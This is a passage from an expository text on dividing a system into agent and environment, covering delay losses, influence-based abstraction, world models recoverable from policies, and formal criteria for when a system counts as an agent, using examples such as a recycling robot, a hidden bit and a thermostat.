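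An agent loses less from delay if it can predict what state the world will be in when its action takes effect. Let p be the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation. In the worst case, the loss from a delay of k steps grows with 1 − pᵏ. For a ten-step delay, 1 − pᵏ is 0 in a deterministic world, about 0.10 if p = 0.99, and about 0.65 if p = 0.9.

Recent experiments with language models show how large these effects can be. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, built 100 small games whose clocks they could slow or stop, which changed the time for thinking but not the task. At normal speed, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 9 percent of the games. It passed 57 percent when the games ran 64 times slower and 75 percent when they paused for each decision. More reasoning raised the pass rate only from 8 to 9 percent in the live games, but from 58 to 66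 percent in versions that didn't require fast reactions.

Letting the model write code raised its live pass rate from 9 to 31 percent. Its scripts monitored the screen and acted between its responses, for example by clicking moving keys within 200 milliseconds. The model and its scripts together could keep up with some games that were too fast for the model alone.

The error also depends on how the agent was trained. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to play Frogger and Snake, and measured time by how many tokens the model could write before the game advanced. With enough tokens per update, a real-time game becomes an ordinary turn-based one. A model trained in games that waited for it to finish reasoning lost at least 97 percent of its reward under the highest time pressure. Their best method trained the model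 in real time, showed it new states while it was still reasoning and gradually shortened the time allowed. That model lost 18 percent on familiar tasks and 31 percent on unfamiliar ones. The turn-based description was therefore accurate about the rules of the game, but it left out the time that thinking takes, which the agent needed to learn about.

### Replacing the rest of the system with its influence

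Another way to handle a leak is to keep a summary of it. A waiter who wants to know when a dish will be ready needs to know only how long it will take, not everything the cook does. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) uses this example to introduce influence-based abstraction, which models a small part of a system in detail and replaces the rest with its effect on that part.

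Let x be the local state, which includes everything that directly affects the agent's observations and rewards. Let u be the outside variables that directly affect x. The agent usually can't see u, but some of the local history, d, helps to predict it. The local dynamics are

P(x′|x,d,a) = Σᵤ T(x′|x,u,a) I(u|d),

where T describes how the local state changes and I(u|d) is the influence of everything outside. If d contains all the relevant local history, nothing is lost. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that the best policy for the local model is also a best response in the full one. The proof holds the policies of any other agents fixed, although these may be learning rules that react to what has happened so far.

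Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, describe a planetary rover that moves more reliably when a satellite sends it a route. Whether the satellite does so may depend on its battery and its other tasks. The rover can ignore both if it records the past steps at which it received a route, since this record contains all the local information about what the satellite will do next.

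Computing the outside world's influence exactly requires remembering whether a route was available at each step, and after 30 steps there are already about a billion possible records. The influence therefore usually has to be estimated with a neural network. Congeduti and colleagues show that the resulting error in the local transition probabilities can't exceed the error in the estimated influence. A result related to the simulation lemma then limits the loss in value, with a bound that grows with the square of the number of steps. A summary of the outside world can thus be good enough over ten steps but have no useful guarantee over a hundred. The same is true of a model that ignores a leak.

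In *Influence-Augmented Local Simulators*, Suau, He and colleagues (2022) apply the method to traffic lights. Traffic all over a city affects an intersection, but only through the road segments that connect it to the rest of the city. They simulate the intersection in detail and train a neural network to predict the traffic arriving on those segments. Policies trained on this small simulator could match those trained on the full one, and took a fraction of the time to train.

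The predictor learns from data collected under one policy, and some patterns in that data may depend on the policy. Suppose the traffic light originally follows the same timetable as its neighbour. Its own green phases then predict when cars will arrive, even if they don't cause the arrivals. Once training changes the timetable, this pattern disappears and the predictor fails. Suau and colleagues call a predictor invariant if, given its inputs, the probabilities of the outside variables are the same under every policy. They show that using the right part of the local history as input guarantees an invariant predictor for policies that use only local information.

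### Noise between distant parts

Influence-based abstraction starts with a system whose parts have few connections. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, has proposed an explanation of why such systems are so common. His 2019 essay *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* uses "abstraction" to mean much the same thing as an effective theory. For example, a logic gate treats both 0.01 and 0.02 volts as zero, and electrical noise rarely makes its output wrong.

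Wentworth later applied the idea to the boundary of an agent. Distant things are separated by many noisy variables, which wipe out most of the detail about each before it reaches the other. Two distant stars affect each other through their masses and motions but hardly at all through the swirls of gas inside them. Similarly, people across the office notice where the robot goes but not the voltages in its processor. The robot's actions are the summary of its state that survives the noise, and its observations are the summary of the office that reaches it through the noise. The boundary between agent and environment needn't be sharp. It makes little difference whether a person begins at the eye or the optic nerve, since both carry nearly the same information about distant things.

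Noise makes ε in the error bound small. Suppose that switching between two programs changes an office thermometer's reading by a thousandth of a degree, while other causes make it fluctuate with a standard deviation of a tenth of a degree. The two distributions of readings are then only 0.004 apart. From one reading, we could guess which program was running with 50.2 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Averaging 10,000 independent readings reduces the noise and raises the accuracy to 69 percent, so noise protects the boundary less well against an observer who keeps a long record. Noise also doesn't reduce the error caused by thinking time, because a robot's one-second delay affects everyone in the office.

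Wentworth claims more broadly that abstraction is the key to embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent can't hold a complete model of the world because the model has to fit inside the agent. The agent also has to find itself in the model to work out what would happen if it acted differently. Wentworth expects that a theory of ordinary abstraction would show how to handle models that include themselves.

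Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted that this would follow so easily. When an agent's model affects the world it describes, as a traffic forecast does, part of the model's usefulness comes from its effects, so accuracy alone isn't a good standard. Demski also suggested that self-reference may change what a belief is. Being unsure about a fact may be fundamentally different from having to treat something as random because it depends on one's own belief. If so, a theory of abstraction that sets self-reference aside could start from the wrong concepts.

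Wentworth wanted to begin with an agent that takes in information and makes a single decision. But Demski thought of agents as processes that learn and persist, and argued that the hardest problems, such as how an agent can trust its later versions, appear only over time. Wentworth answered that people recognised cats as goal-seeking long before they knew anything about evolution. Another commenter noted that finding a nearly optimal abstraction of a game with hidden information usually takes at least as much work as solving the game.

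For an MDP, the noise proposal is useful even if Demski is right about embedded agency in general. It explains why so many systems have a workable boundary, and it suggests that a boundary will fail wherever something amplifies or accumulates the details that noise would normally hide. But it doesn't give the size of the leak in a particular robot, which has to be measured.

### Testing a division

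If the division is exact, P(s′|s,a) stays the same when the policy changes. To test this, we hold the state and action fixed, vary the policy or the agent's internals, and check whether the frequencies of the next states change. For the recycling robot, we could compare searches that start with a high battery when a short list of rules controls the robot and when a large neural network does. If the battery stays high 90 percent of the time with the rules and 80 percent with the network, the network's power consumption is probably affecting the result.

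We should choose the program at random, so that nothing like the temperature of the office affects both the choice and the result. How long each program has been running also matters. A program that often lets the battery run flat wears it out, which makes later searches go worse even without any side effects, and the state doesn't include this wear. We can tell wear apart from a leak by switching programs for a single step after the same history. If the frequencies still change, something about the program itself is leaking.

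A failed test often suggests how to repair the model. If two programs carry out "search" differently, the model needs a separate action for each. If one program thinks for longer, we can make thinking time an action or make the faster program wait until both take equally long.

Passing the test is weaker evidence, because small leaks are hard to detect. We need about 15,000 searches with each program to have an 80 percent chance of noticing a drop from 0.9 to 0.89. At γ = 0.99, keeping the worst possible loss below 1 percent of the return requires an ε of about 0.0001, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift that small would take about 140 million searches with each program. Leaks that lead to something the model rules out are easier to find. If the robot catches fire once in 10,000 steps, about 30,000 steps give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fire. Even then, the result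 covers only the programs we have run, and a new policy may use the processor in a way that none of them did.

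## Is a divided model simpler than a model of the whole?

An effective theory of a gas replaces more than 10²² molecules with a few numbers. Dividing a system into agent and environment doesn't always simplify the model in this way. In one small example, a model that predicts what the two parts will do together needs five states, while an exact model of the environment alone needs infinitely many.

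### Three prediction tasks

The example comes from *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, by Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues. As we saw earlier, their environment model predicts observations for any future actions, their agent model does the reverse, and their joint model predicts the whole record. Each state of a model is a class of histories that predict alike. For the environment model, two histories h and h′ share a state if

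P(future observations | future actions, h) = P(future observations | future actions, h′)

for every possible sequence of future actions. The agent model uses the same condition with actions and observations exchanged. In the joint model, two histories share a state if they give the same probabilities for the whole future record.

An exact model that works from histories needs at least one state for each distinct set of predictions. If it merged two histories with different predictions, it would be wrong about at least one of them. *AI in a vat* (2025) proves that, for environments, merging states with the same predictions leads to the same smallest model, whichever predictive model we start from.

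### A hidden bit

The environment in the example contains one hidden bit. Action 0 resets the bit by tossing a fair coin, and action 1 leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent gets a reading of the bit. The reading is wrong with a fixed probability below one half, say 0.1.

After a reset and a reading of 1, the odds that the bit is 1 are 9 to 1. While the agent holds the bit, each further reading of 1 multiplies the odds by nine and each reading of 0 divides them by nine. So the odds depend only on the lead, the number of 1s minus the number of 0s since the last reset.

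| Lead | Chance that the bit is 1 | Chance of reading 1 next if the agent holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.8902 |
| 3 | 0.9986 | 0.8989 |
| 4 | 0.9998 | 0.8999 |

The chance in the last column keeps rising towards 0.9 without reaching it, so no two leads give the same prediction. An agent may hold the bit for any number of steps, so the lead can be any whole number. The environment model therefore needs infinitely many states.

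The environment is still simple to write down as a POMDP, with two hidden states and a few probabilities. We need infinitely many states only when we predict from the record, because we then have to track how strong the evidence about the bit is. We could stop counting at a lead of 5 in either direction, which leaves 11 states. That changes the forecast for the next reading by less than 0.00002 at first, and larger errors appear only after several misleading readings close together.

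We now connect the environment to a controller with three memory states. In "reset" it takes action 0 and moves to "hold". In "hold" it takes action 1, then moves to "hold again" if it reads a 1 and back to "reset" if it reads a 0. In "hold again" it takes action 1 and returns to "reset" whatever it reads. The agent model needs all three states. Although "hold" and "hold again" both take action 1, they lead to different next actions after a reading of 1.

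The joint model needs five states.

| Controller's memory | Lead | Chance of reading 1 next | State after a 1 | State after a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Any | 0.5 | Hold, lead 1 | Hold, lead −1 |
| Hold | 1 | 0.82 | Hold again, lead 2 | Reset |
| Hold | −1 | 0.18 | Hold again, lead 0 | Reset |
| Hold again | 2 | 0.89 | Reset | Reset |
| Hold again | 0 | 0.5 | Reset | Reset |

The controller resets so soon that only nine combinations of memory and lead occur. In five of them it is about to reset, so everything it has learned about the bit is irrelevant and the five merge into one state. Baltieri and colleagues show that the joint model never needs more states than there are such combinations, as long as the environment state and the agent state together suffice to predict the joint future.

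### Restricting the environment to what happens

The environment model is infinite because it has to cover actions this controller never takes, such as holding the bit a hundred times. Baltieri and colleagues therefore define a restricted environment model, which covers only the actions the agent might take after a given history. Any other action leads to an extra "not covered" state, which the model never leaves.

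They prove that the joint model determines this restricted model completely. If two histories give the same probabilities for every joint future, they also give the same probability for each observation after an action that might occur, because

P(o|a, history) = P(a and o|history) / P(a|history).

Two histories that share a joint state therefore share a restricted environment state, and the restricted model has at most one more state than the joint model. In the example, the restricted model has six states. The same theorem holds for the agent, with actions and observations exchanged.

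This is how we recovered the effect of a search from the recycling robot's recorded actions. The formula fails when P(a|history) is zero. We could replace the hidden-bit environment with one that flips the bit on every third hold in a row. The controller never holds three times in a row, so the joint record would stay the same.

### What the extra states are for

A joint model can be small because it describes only one policy. Suppose we want to guess the hidden bit by majority vote. The controller gets at most three readings between resets, and a vote over three readings is right 97.2 percent of the time. From the environment model, we can calculate that a controller that took five readings would be right 99.1 percent of the time. We can't calculate this from the five-state joint model, because it has no states for a longer hold.

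A model may need to predict what happens under several policies, but not under all of them. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls two models equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they give the same results in the Bellman equation's one-step update. As the set grows, fewer models are equivalent to the true environment, until only the exact one remains. A modeller who cares about only a few policies can therefore use a simpler model.

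A model simplified in this way may be inaccurate if the policy later changes. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, plans with a learned model that only has to predict quantities useful for choosing moves, such as values and rewards. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that this model generally gave inaccurate estimates of how well other policies would perform, especially those very different from the policy that had collected its data. MuZero also learns which moves are likely to be good, and this steers its search towards situations where the model is more accurate.

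Effort can be measured by the number of entries in a model's transition tables as well as by its number of states. Suppose an agent with 1,000 memory states and an environment with 1,000 states affect each other through ten actions and ten observations. A single table for the closed chain has a million rows and a million columns, or 10¹² entries. If the chain factorises, each part needs a table of 1,000 × 10 × 1,000 entries. The two tables together have 20 million entries, 50,000 times fewer than the single table.

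Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, study this kind of saving within an environment. Combining two components multiplies their numbers of states. To track a robot's position on a 100 by 100 grid, a single component needs 10,000 states, while separate components for the horizontal and vertical positions need 100 each. Boyd and colleagues develop methods for finding such components in an undivided model. The methods cover only components without feedback between them, so they don't directly apply to the loop between agent and environment.

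Dividing the model therefore simplifies it most when the agent and environment are both complicated, the interface between them is narrow, and many combinations of their states occur. A joint model is usually simpler if the policy limits them to a few combinations and nobody plans to change the policy.

### Reading the environment out of a policy

An agent that can achieve many goals in an environment has to respond to how that environment works, so its policy may already contain much of what is in P. Counting the entries of the two tables does not account for any such overlap.

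*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a precise version of this. The environment is an MDP without rewards. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities stay the same over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy that maps a history and a goal to an action.

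A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "eventually reach the charger, then have a high battery at the next step", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

To extract a transition probability, we offer the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose we want to know how often the recycling robot's battery is high after a search on a low battery. (The true probability is 0.4.) The goal is to do one of the following:

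- search now, and later have at most k of 100 low-battery searches end with a high battery
- wait now, and later have more than k of them end with a high battery

The agent can't change the odds of a search, so the best it can do is pick the likelier bet. Its first action shows which one it picked. We only need the policy's first action as we raise k, so we don't have to run any of the 100 searches.

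The chance of at most 39 high batteries is 46 percent, and the chance of at most 40 is 54 percent. A perfect agent therefore switches from waiting to searching at k = 40. The estimated transition probability is (k − ½)/100, or 0.395. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 might switch at 39, 40 or 41, which gives an estimate between 0.385 and 0.405. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives an approximate copy of P.

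Each of the 100 searches counts as two subgoals, and the first action adds one more, so this goal has a depth of 201. In general, if p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For the robot with δ = 0.2, the bound is about 0.055, so the estimate can be much more accurate than the bound guarantees. The bound shrinks as the agent becomes able to achieve deeper goals, even if its failure rate stays high. For the same guarantee, an agent with δ = 0.9 needs goals about ten times as deep as a perfect agent does.

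The policy may still contain very little information about rare events. If a search starts a fire once in 10,000 times, the error bound at depth 201 is 0.001 even for a perfect agent, which is ten times the true probability. Errors this small can matter over a long horizon, as they did for the overheating robot.

The result depends on the agent having goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next state needs no model of the probabilities. It only has to know which action is best for each goal. For example, if all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, whatever the probabilities are.

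The bets also require the agent to commit before it has tried anything. An agent that arrives in an unknown office, experiments for a day and then performs well may choose the wrong bet at the start. The theorem therefore applies to agents that are already competent when they receive a goal, but not to every agent that could become competent.

### How much does the result cover?

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee, but the extraction still worked. However, these agents planned with an explicit model of the environment, so the experiment shows that we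 can recover such a model from behaviour, but not that agents trained without one acquire it.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) extracts the dynamics of a simulated two-jointed arm from an agent trained without a model. It uses the agent's Q-values, which are estimates of the return from each action. The agent had trained on only four goals for the position of the arm's fingertip, but a new policy trained entirely inside the extracted model was nearly optimal on all three test tasks. Better agents tended to yield more accurate models. This extraction is easier than the one in the theorem because Q-values contain more information than the policy's choices do.

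The theorem's most demanding assumption is that the agent is competent at every goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider deterministic policies that use only the present state and the goal. They prove that if such a policy isn't optimal, then for any fixed failure rate below 1, it will fail more often than that at some sufficiently deep goal. For these policies, we therefore can't make the error vanish by holding δ fixed and increasing the depth. Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on that transition, its policy must encode that transition's probability accurately, even if it is wrong about the rest of the environment. The test takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge but can't be used to learn about an unknown environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know*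 (2026) relaxes the assumption by limiting the agent's average failure over a family of goals instead of its worst failure.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that an agent can't avoid the result by randomizing its choices either. But the failure rate must be below one half in this case, because an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the two bets always has at least half the best chance of success, even though its choices reveal nothing.

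The theorem also extends to agents that can't see the state, even if all states look the same to them, because the goals still refer to the hidden states. An agent could achieve such a goal without noticing, but it has to know the hidden probabilities to choose the better bet. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent needn't know the underlying environment. In the hidden-bit example, an agent could therefore be optimal at getting certain readings without having a model of the bit.

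### Separate terms, shared information

The word "contain" in the title of Richens and colleagues' paper refers to information, meaning that someone who has the policy can compute an approximate copy of P. *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses that this doesn't show how the agent represents the model internally, or whether it does at all. To compute the model, we also need to know which goal the agent is pursuing, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a model.

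A 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby is summarized by the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues argue that it proves much less. Under strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible follows a deterministic policy. That policy could be to take the same action in every state, in which case we could learn nothing about the environment from it.

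π and P can overlap even when the factorisation is exact, because factorisation concerns how the next state depends on the present one, not how the two tables came about. Suppose an engineer moves a competent robot to an office where searches drain the battery twice as often. The closed chain there is the product of the new dynamics and the old policy, which still encodes the old office. In the old office, the policy and the dynamics overlapped because training had fitted the policy to the dynamics. Someone with the policy for every goal would have learned little more from P, and someone with P and a list of goals could have computed a good policy by planning.

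A policy for a single task may encode almost nothing about its environment. The controller in the hidden-bit example follows the same three-state rule whether 1 percent or 40 percent of the readings are wrong, so we can't work out the error rate from the rule.

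## What makes one of the parts an agent?

The thermostat we saw earlier, which turns the heater on only when the room is cold, factorises exactly from that room. The two are coupled machines, and mathematically, either one can be called the agent. Yet most people would say that the thermostat keeps the room warm rather than that the room keeps the heater running. Something other than factorisation has to justify this preference.

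Researchers have long disagreed about whether a thermostat is an agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) describes how some authors count even thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others insist that such things only behave as if they were. The thermostat is therefore a good test case for the proposed criteria.

### Which description predicts better?

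Daniel Dennett described two strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about how the system is built. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and work out what such an agent would do. On Dennett's view, the intentional stance suits a system if it helps us predict what the system will do. It doesn't help with a falling stone, since "the stone wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve of its path. It helps a great deal with a program that plays Go, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a mechanical description of the program, which is a huge list of numbers.

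Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a calculation. A device, in their terms, is a system that we describe by a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An agent is one that we describe by a goal, on the assumption that it usually takes the best action for reaching that goal. The observer begins with a range of devices and a range of goals, each with a prior probability. Let M_d be the average probability that the devices give to the system's recorded actions, weighted by those priors, and let M_g be the same average for the goals. If the observer initially considers "agent" and "device" equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

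P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four balloons. Their devices choose each move based on the cell in front and the previous move. Their agents head for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The scores below are −ln M_d and −ln M_g, so a lower score means a better prediction.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score |
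|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of the necessary 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Set off for one balloon, then turned towards another | 64.5 | 92.1 with a fixed goal, 30.3 if goals can change |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path is about 940 times as likely under the agent description as under the device description. The path with a change of direction looks like a device to an observer who assumes that goals are fixed, but like an agent to one who allows them to change. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer, and call their definition of agency relative.

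They treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to describe. A small calculation shows how much the result depends on the goals the observer considers. There are eight ways to assign "on" or "off" to a cold, mild and hot room. Suppose the observer gives each of these devices a prior of 1/8, and considers three goals, a cold, mild or hot room, with a prior of 1/3 each, where only the goal of a mild room leads to the thermostat's actual rule. Once the record includes all three temperatures, M_d is 1/8 and M_g is 1/3, so the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 8/11, or 73 percent. If the observer had considered 24 equally likely goals and only one fitted, the probability would be 25 percent. A longer record would change neither figure, because both descriptions already predict every action perfectly.

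An observer could try to avoid this by giving shorter descriptions higher priors. But a device description can contain a planning program and a goal, so it never has to be longer than the agent description by more than the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues also consider priors that penalise slow computations. Under these priors, agent descriptions are not penalised for the time spent planning, so almost everything may look like an agent. To correct for this, they suggest counting each bit of a goal's description twice. Whether a borderline system is classed as an agent therefore depends partly on the rule for counting bits.

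### Reading beliefs into the machine

Predicting a machine's behaviour well doesn't show whether its internal states behave like beliefs. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) make behaving like beliefs the criterion for interpreting the machine as an agent. They assume we know how the machine works inside. It has a state m, which determines its action ω(m), and it moves to a new state m′ when it receives an input i. To interpret it as an agent, we supply a POMDP and a map ψ that assigns to each machine state a probability distribution over the POMDP's hidden states. This distribution is what the machine "believes" in that state.

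The interpretation has to meet two conditions. Let κ(h′,i|h,a) be the probability, in the POMDP, that action a in hidden state h leads to hidden state h′ and input i. The beliefs must then change according to Bayes' rule. For a = ω(m) and any input that the POMDP makes possible,

ψ(h′|m′) = Σₕ κ(h′,i|h,a) ψ(h|m) / Σₕ Σₕ″ κ(h″,i|h,a) ψ(h|m).

The machine must also take the best action given its beliefs, so ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)), where π* is an optimal policy for the POMDP.

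Biehl and Virgo give the example of a machine whose state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that a hidden variable is in the first of its two states. If the number is 0, an input of 1 changes it to 0.25 and an input of 2 changes it to 0.67, as Bayes' rule requires for their POMDP. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and the other when it is above, which is the optimal policy.

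The thermostat passes more easily. We can interpret "heater on" as certainty that the room is cold and "heater off" as certainty that it isn't. With a reliable sensor and suitable rewards for warmth and for saving fuel, both conditions hold. But they also hold if we suppose that the thermostat is shown the results of repeated coin tosses and rewarded for naming each one. "Heater on" then means "heads", and the thermostat acts optimally in this supposed game, although there is no coin and no reward. Biehl and Virgo deliberately allow the POMDP to differ from the real environment, because an agent with a false model can still reason consistently.

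This freedom makes the test very easy for deterministic machines to pass. For any such machine, we can invent a POMDP whose hidden state copies the machine's state and whose reward is 1 for whatever the machine does and 0 for anything else. But a device that switches the heater at random fails. Both of its states can follow the same input, so both must stand for the same belief, yet they lead to different actions. The test also requires exact Bayesian updating, so a sophisticated robot that only approximates Bayes' rule may fail under the interpretation its designer intended.

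Restricting the model to the real environment narrows the choice but still leaves one. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a deterministic world, we can interpret any machine that keeps a system within an acceptable range as having beliefs about its actual environment. The paper treats beliefs as sets of possibilities instead of probabilities.

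For example, suppose the acceptable range is 19 to 25 °C. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 20 °C or below, turns it off at 24 °C or above, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the room starts at 20 °C with the heater on, the temperature cycles between 20 °C and 24 °C. We can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 20 and 23 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is between 21 and 24 °C. After each reading, the belief is less precise than it could be, but the theorem permits this as forgetting.

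A wider set of starting conditions also keeps the room in range, and with that set we would interpret "on" as "between 19 and 24" and "off" as "between 20 and 25". The thermostat is the same, and neither interpretation is wrong. Even a doorstop has beliefs in this sense, but it has only one state, so its beliefs never change. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, and they expect most systems of interest to fall between the two.

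### Judging by behaviour alone

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) ignores internal states and considers only how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. It pairs this behaviour with an imagined environment that sometimes produces a success signal, which the system can't see. A system acts rationally for that environment if no other behaviour has a higher chance of at least one success.

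McGregor and colleagues prove that a behaviour is the only optimal one for some such environment if and only if it is deterministic. The "if" direction holds because, for any deterministic system, we can define an environment where success remains possible only as long as the system does exactly what it in fact does. Both the thermostat and a heater that is stuck on meet this condition, so behaviour alone can't separate agents from devices if any goal is allowed. McGregor and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the method in *Agents and Devices*, which assumes that the observer already has separate lists of agents and devices.

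The beliefs that fit a rational system can also differ from those of a well-informed observer. Suppose a system's goal is to succeed at least once. It succeeds at the first step with probability 0.9 and then enters situation X; otherwise it enters situation Y. It can't tell which situation it is in. Action A brings success in X, and action B brings success in Y. An observer would say that the system is probably in X, but the system has already succeeded if it is there. Choosing A therefore leaves the chance of at least one success at 0.9, while choosing B raises it to 1, so the system should act as if it were certainly in Y. McGregor and colleagues show that a rational system's beliefs can always be updated by Bayes' rule plus the assumption that success hasn't happened yet.

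Limits on memory change which behaviours a goal can single out. A driver who must take the second of two identical exits, but can't remember passing the first, will fail by always turning off or by never turning off. The best the driver can do is turn off at each exit with probability one half, which succeeds a quarter of the time. So this goal singles out a random behaviour, which no goal could do for a system without such limits. McGregor and colleagues have no method yet for distinguishing natural attributions of goals from contrived ones, but they suspect that limits like these will help.

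### Would the policy change if the world did?

A rock that happens to fit a pipe is optimal for blocking it. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that a method like Orseau and colleagues' may classify the rock as an agent, because the method considers only what the rock actually does. They add that if a system has only a few possible behaviours, a goal can't shorten its description by much. By their own criterion, an agent would change its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The rock doesn't meet this criterion, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

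In their smallest example, a mouse is in the middle of three squares. The mouse decides to go left or right (D), which affects where it ends up (X), which affects whether it gets cheese (U). The causal graph is D → X → U. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability p and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q.

| p | q | Chance of cheese if the mouse goes right | Chance if it goes left | Best choice |
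|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |

Kenton and colleagues add a second layer to the graph, with a "mechanism" node for each variable. The mechanisms of X and U are p and q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter changes p or q, gives the mouse enough trials to notice, and checks whether the decision rule changes. It changes in either case, so the second layer has arrows from p and q to the rule.

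Two further experiments separate the mouse's goal from its means. If cheese no longer depends on where the mouse is, the mouse stops responding to changes in p, so its position matters only as a means to the cheese. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, it stops responding to both p and q, so its responses had a purpose. The algorithm therefore labels D as a decision and U as what the mouse values.

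Suppose someone replaces the thermostat's heater with a cooler. The thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder. By this criterion, the finished thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, but the trained policy generally isn't, because it no longer adapts.

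This criterion breaks the symmetry between the two coupled machines. Kenton and colleagues require an agent's policy to change when P does, whereas an MDP assumes that P stays the same whatever the policy. The room fails their test because rewiring the thermostat doesn't change how its walls lose heat. The criterion also implies that the table π in an MDP isn't itself an agent, though an agent may have produced it. The agent is whatever chose π in view of P, such as an engineer, a learning algorithm or natural selection.

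The algorithm has known limitations. When a person and a robot share the same goal, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It also requires experiments that the system can notice and respond to, which are easier to run in a simulation than on an animal or a company.

### Four conditions and the frame behind each

In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a definition of agency for both living and artificial systems. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* divides their definition into four conditions, splitting the original's single condition about norms into two.

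| Condition | What it requires | A thermostat passes if | A thermostat fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | A boundary separates the system from its surroundings | We count the sensor and switch as one unit | We count them as parts of the house |
| Source of action | The system itself originates what it does | We start the causal story at the switch | We trace the switching back to the room's temperature |
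| Norms | Goals regulate how it deals with its surroundings | We accept "keep the room mild" as its goal | We accept only goals that a system sets for itself |
| Adaptivity | It adjusts its behaviour in pursuit of those goals | A change of output is enough | The rule itself has to change |

The paper's thesis is that each condition depends on a choice that the system doesn't determine, and that these choices together make up a reference frame. For individuality, the choice is where to draw the boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, who may use it as part of the body or treat it as an object.

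Judging whether a system is the source of its actions requires choosing which causal variables to include. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* relies on Kenton and colleagues, who concede that leaving variables out can change their conclusions. If the causal graph omits a decision, their algorithm may label the decision's effects as decisions instead. They also analyse a learning system in which a critic predicts rewards and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. The system contains two agents with different goals when all the variables are included, but is a single reward-seeking agent when some are left out.

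The condition about norms is the hardest to pin down, because we can attribute a goal to anything with outputs. We could say, for example, that a broken thermostat stuck on one setting wants that setting. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, has a precise form of this problem. If the reward is zero in every state, every policy has a value of zero, so any behaviour is optimal. Researchers exclude the zero reward by adding a principle to the frame, such as a preference for rewards that explain the behaviour without assuming more than necessary.

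Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes we count. The thermostat adjusts its output to the temperature but never changes its rule. A thermostat could learn from experience to reverse its rule when someone installed a cooler, but it would still be following a fixed rule if we defined the rule as covering its whole history of readings. Kenton and colleagues avoid this difficulty by dividing time into rounds, keeping the decision rule fixed within a round and letting it change between rounds. The modeller decides where one round ends and the next begins.

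### A boundary between levels

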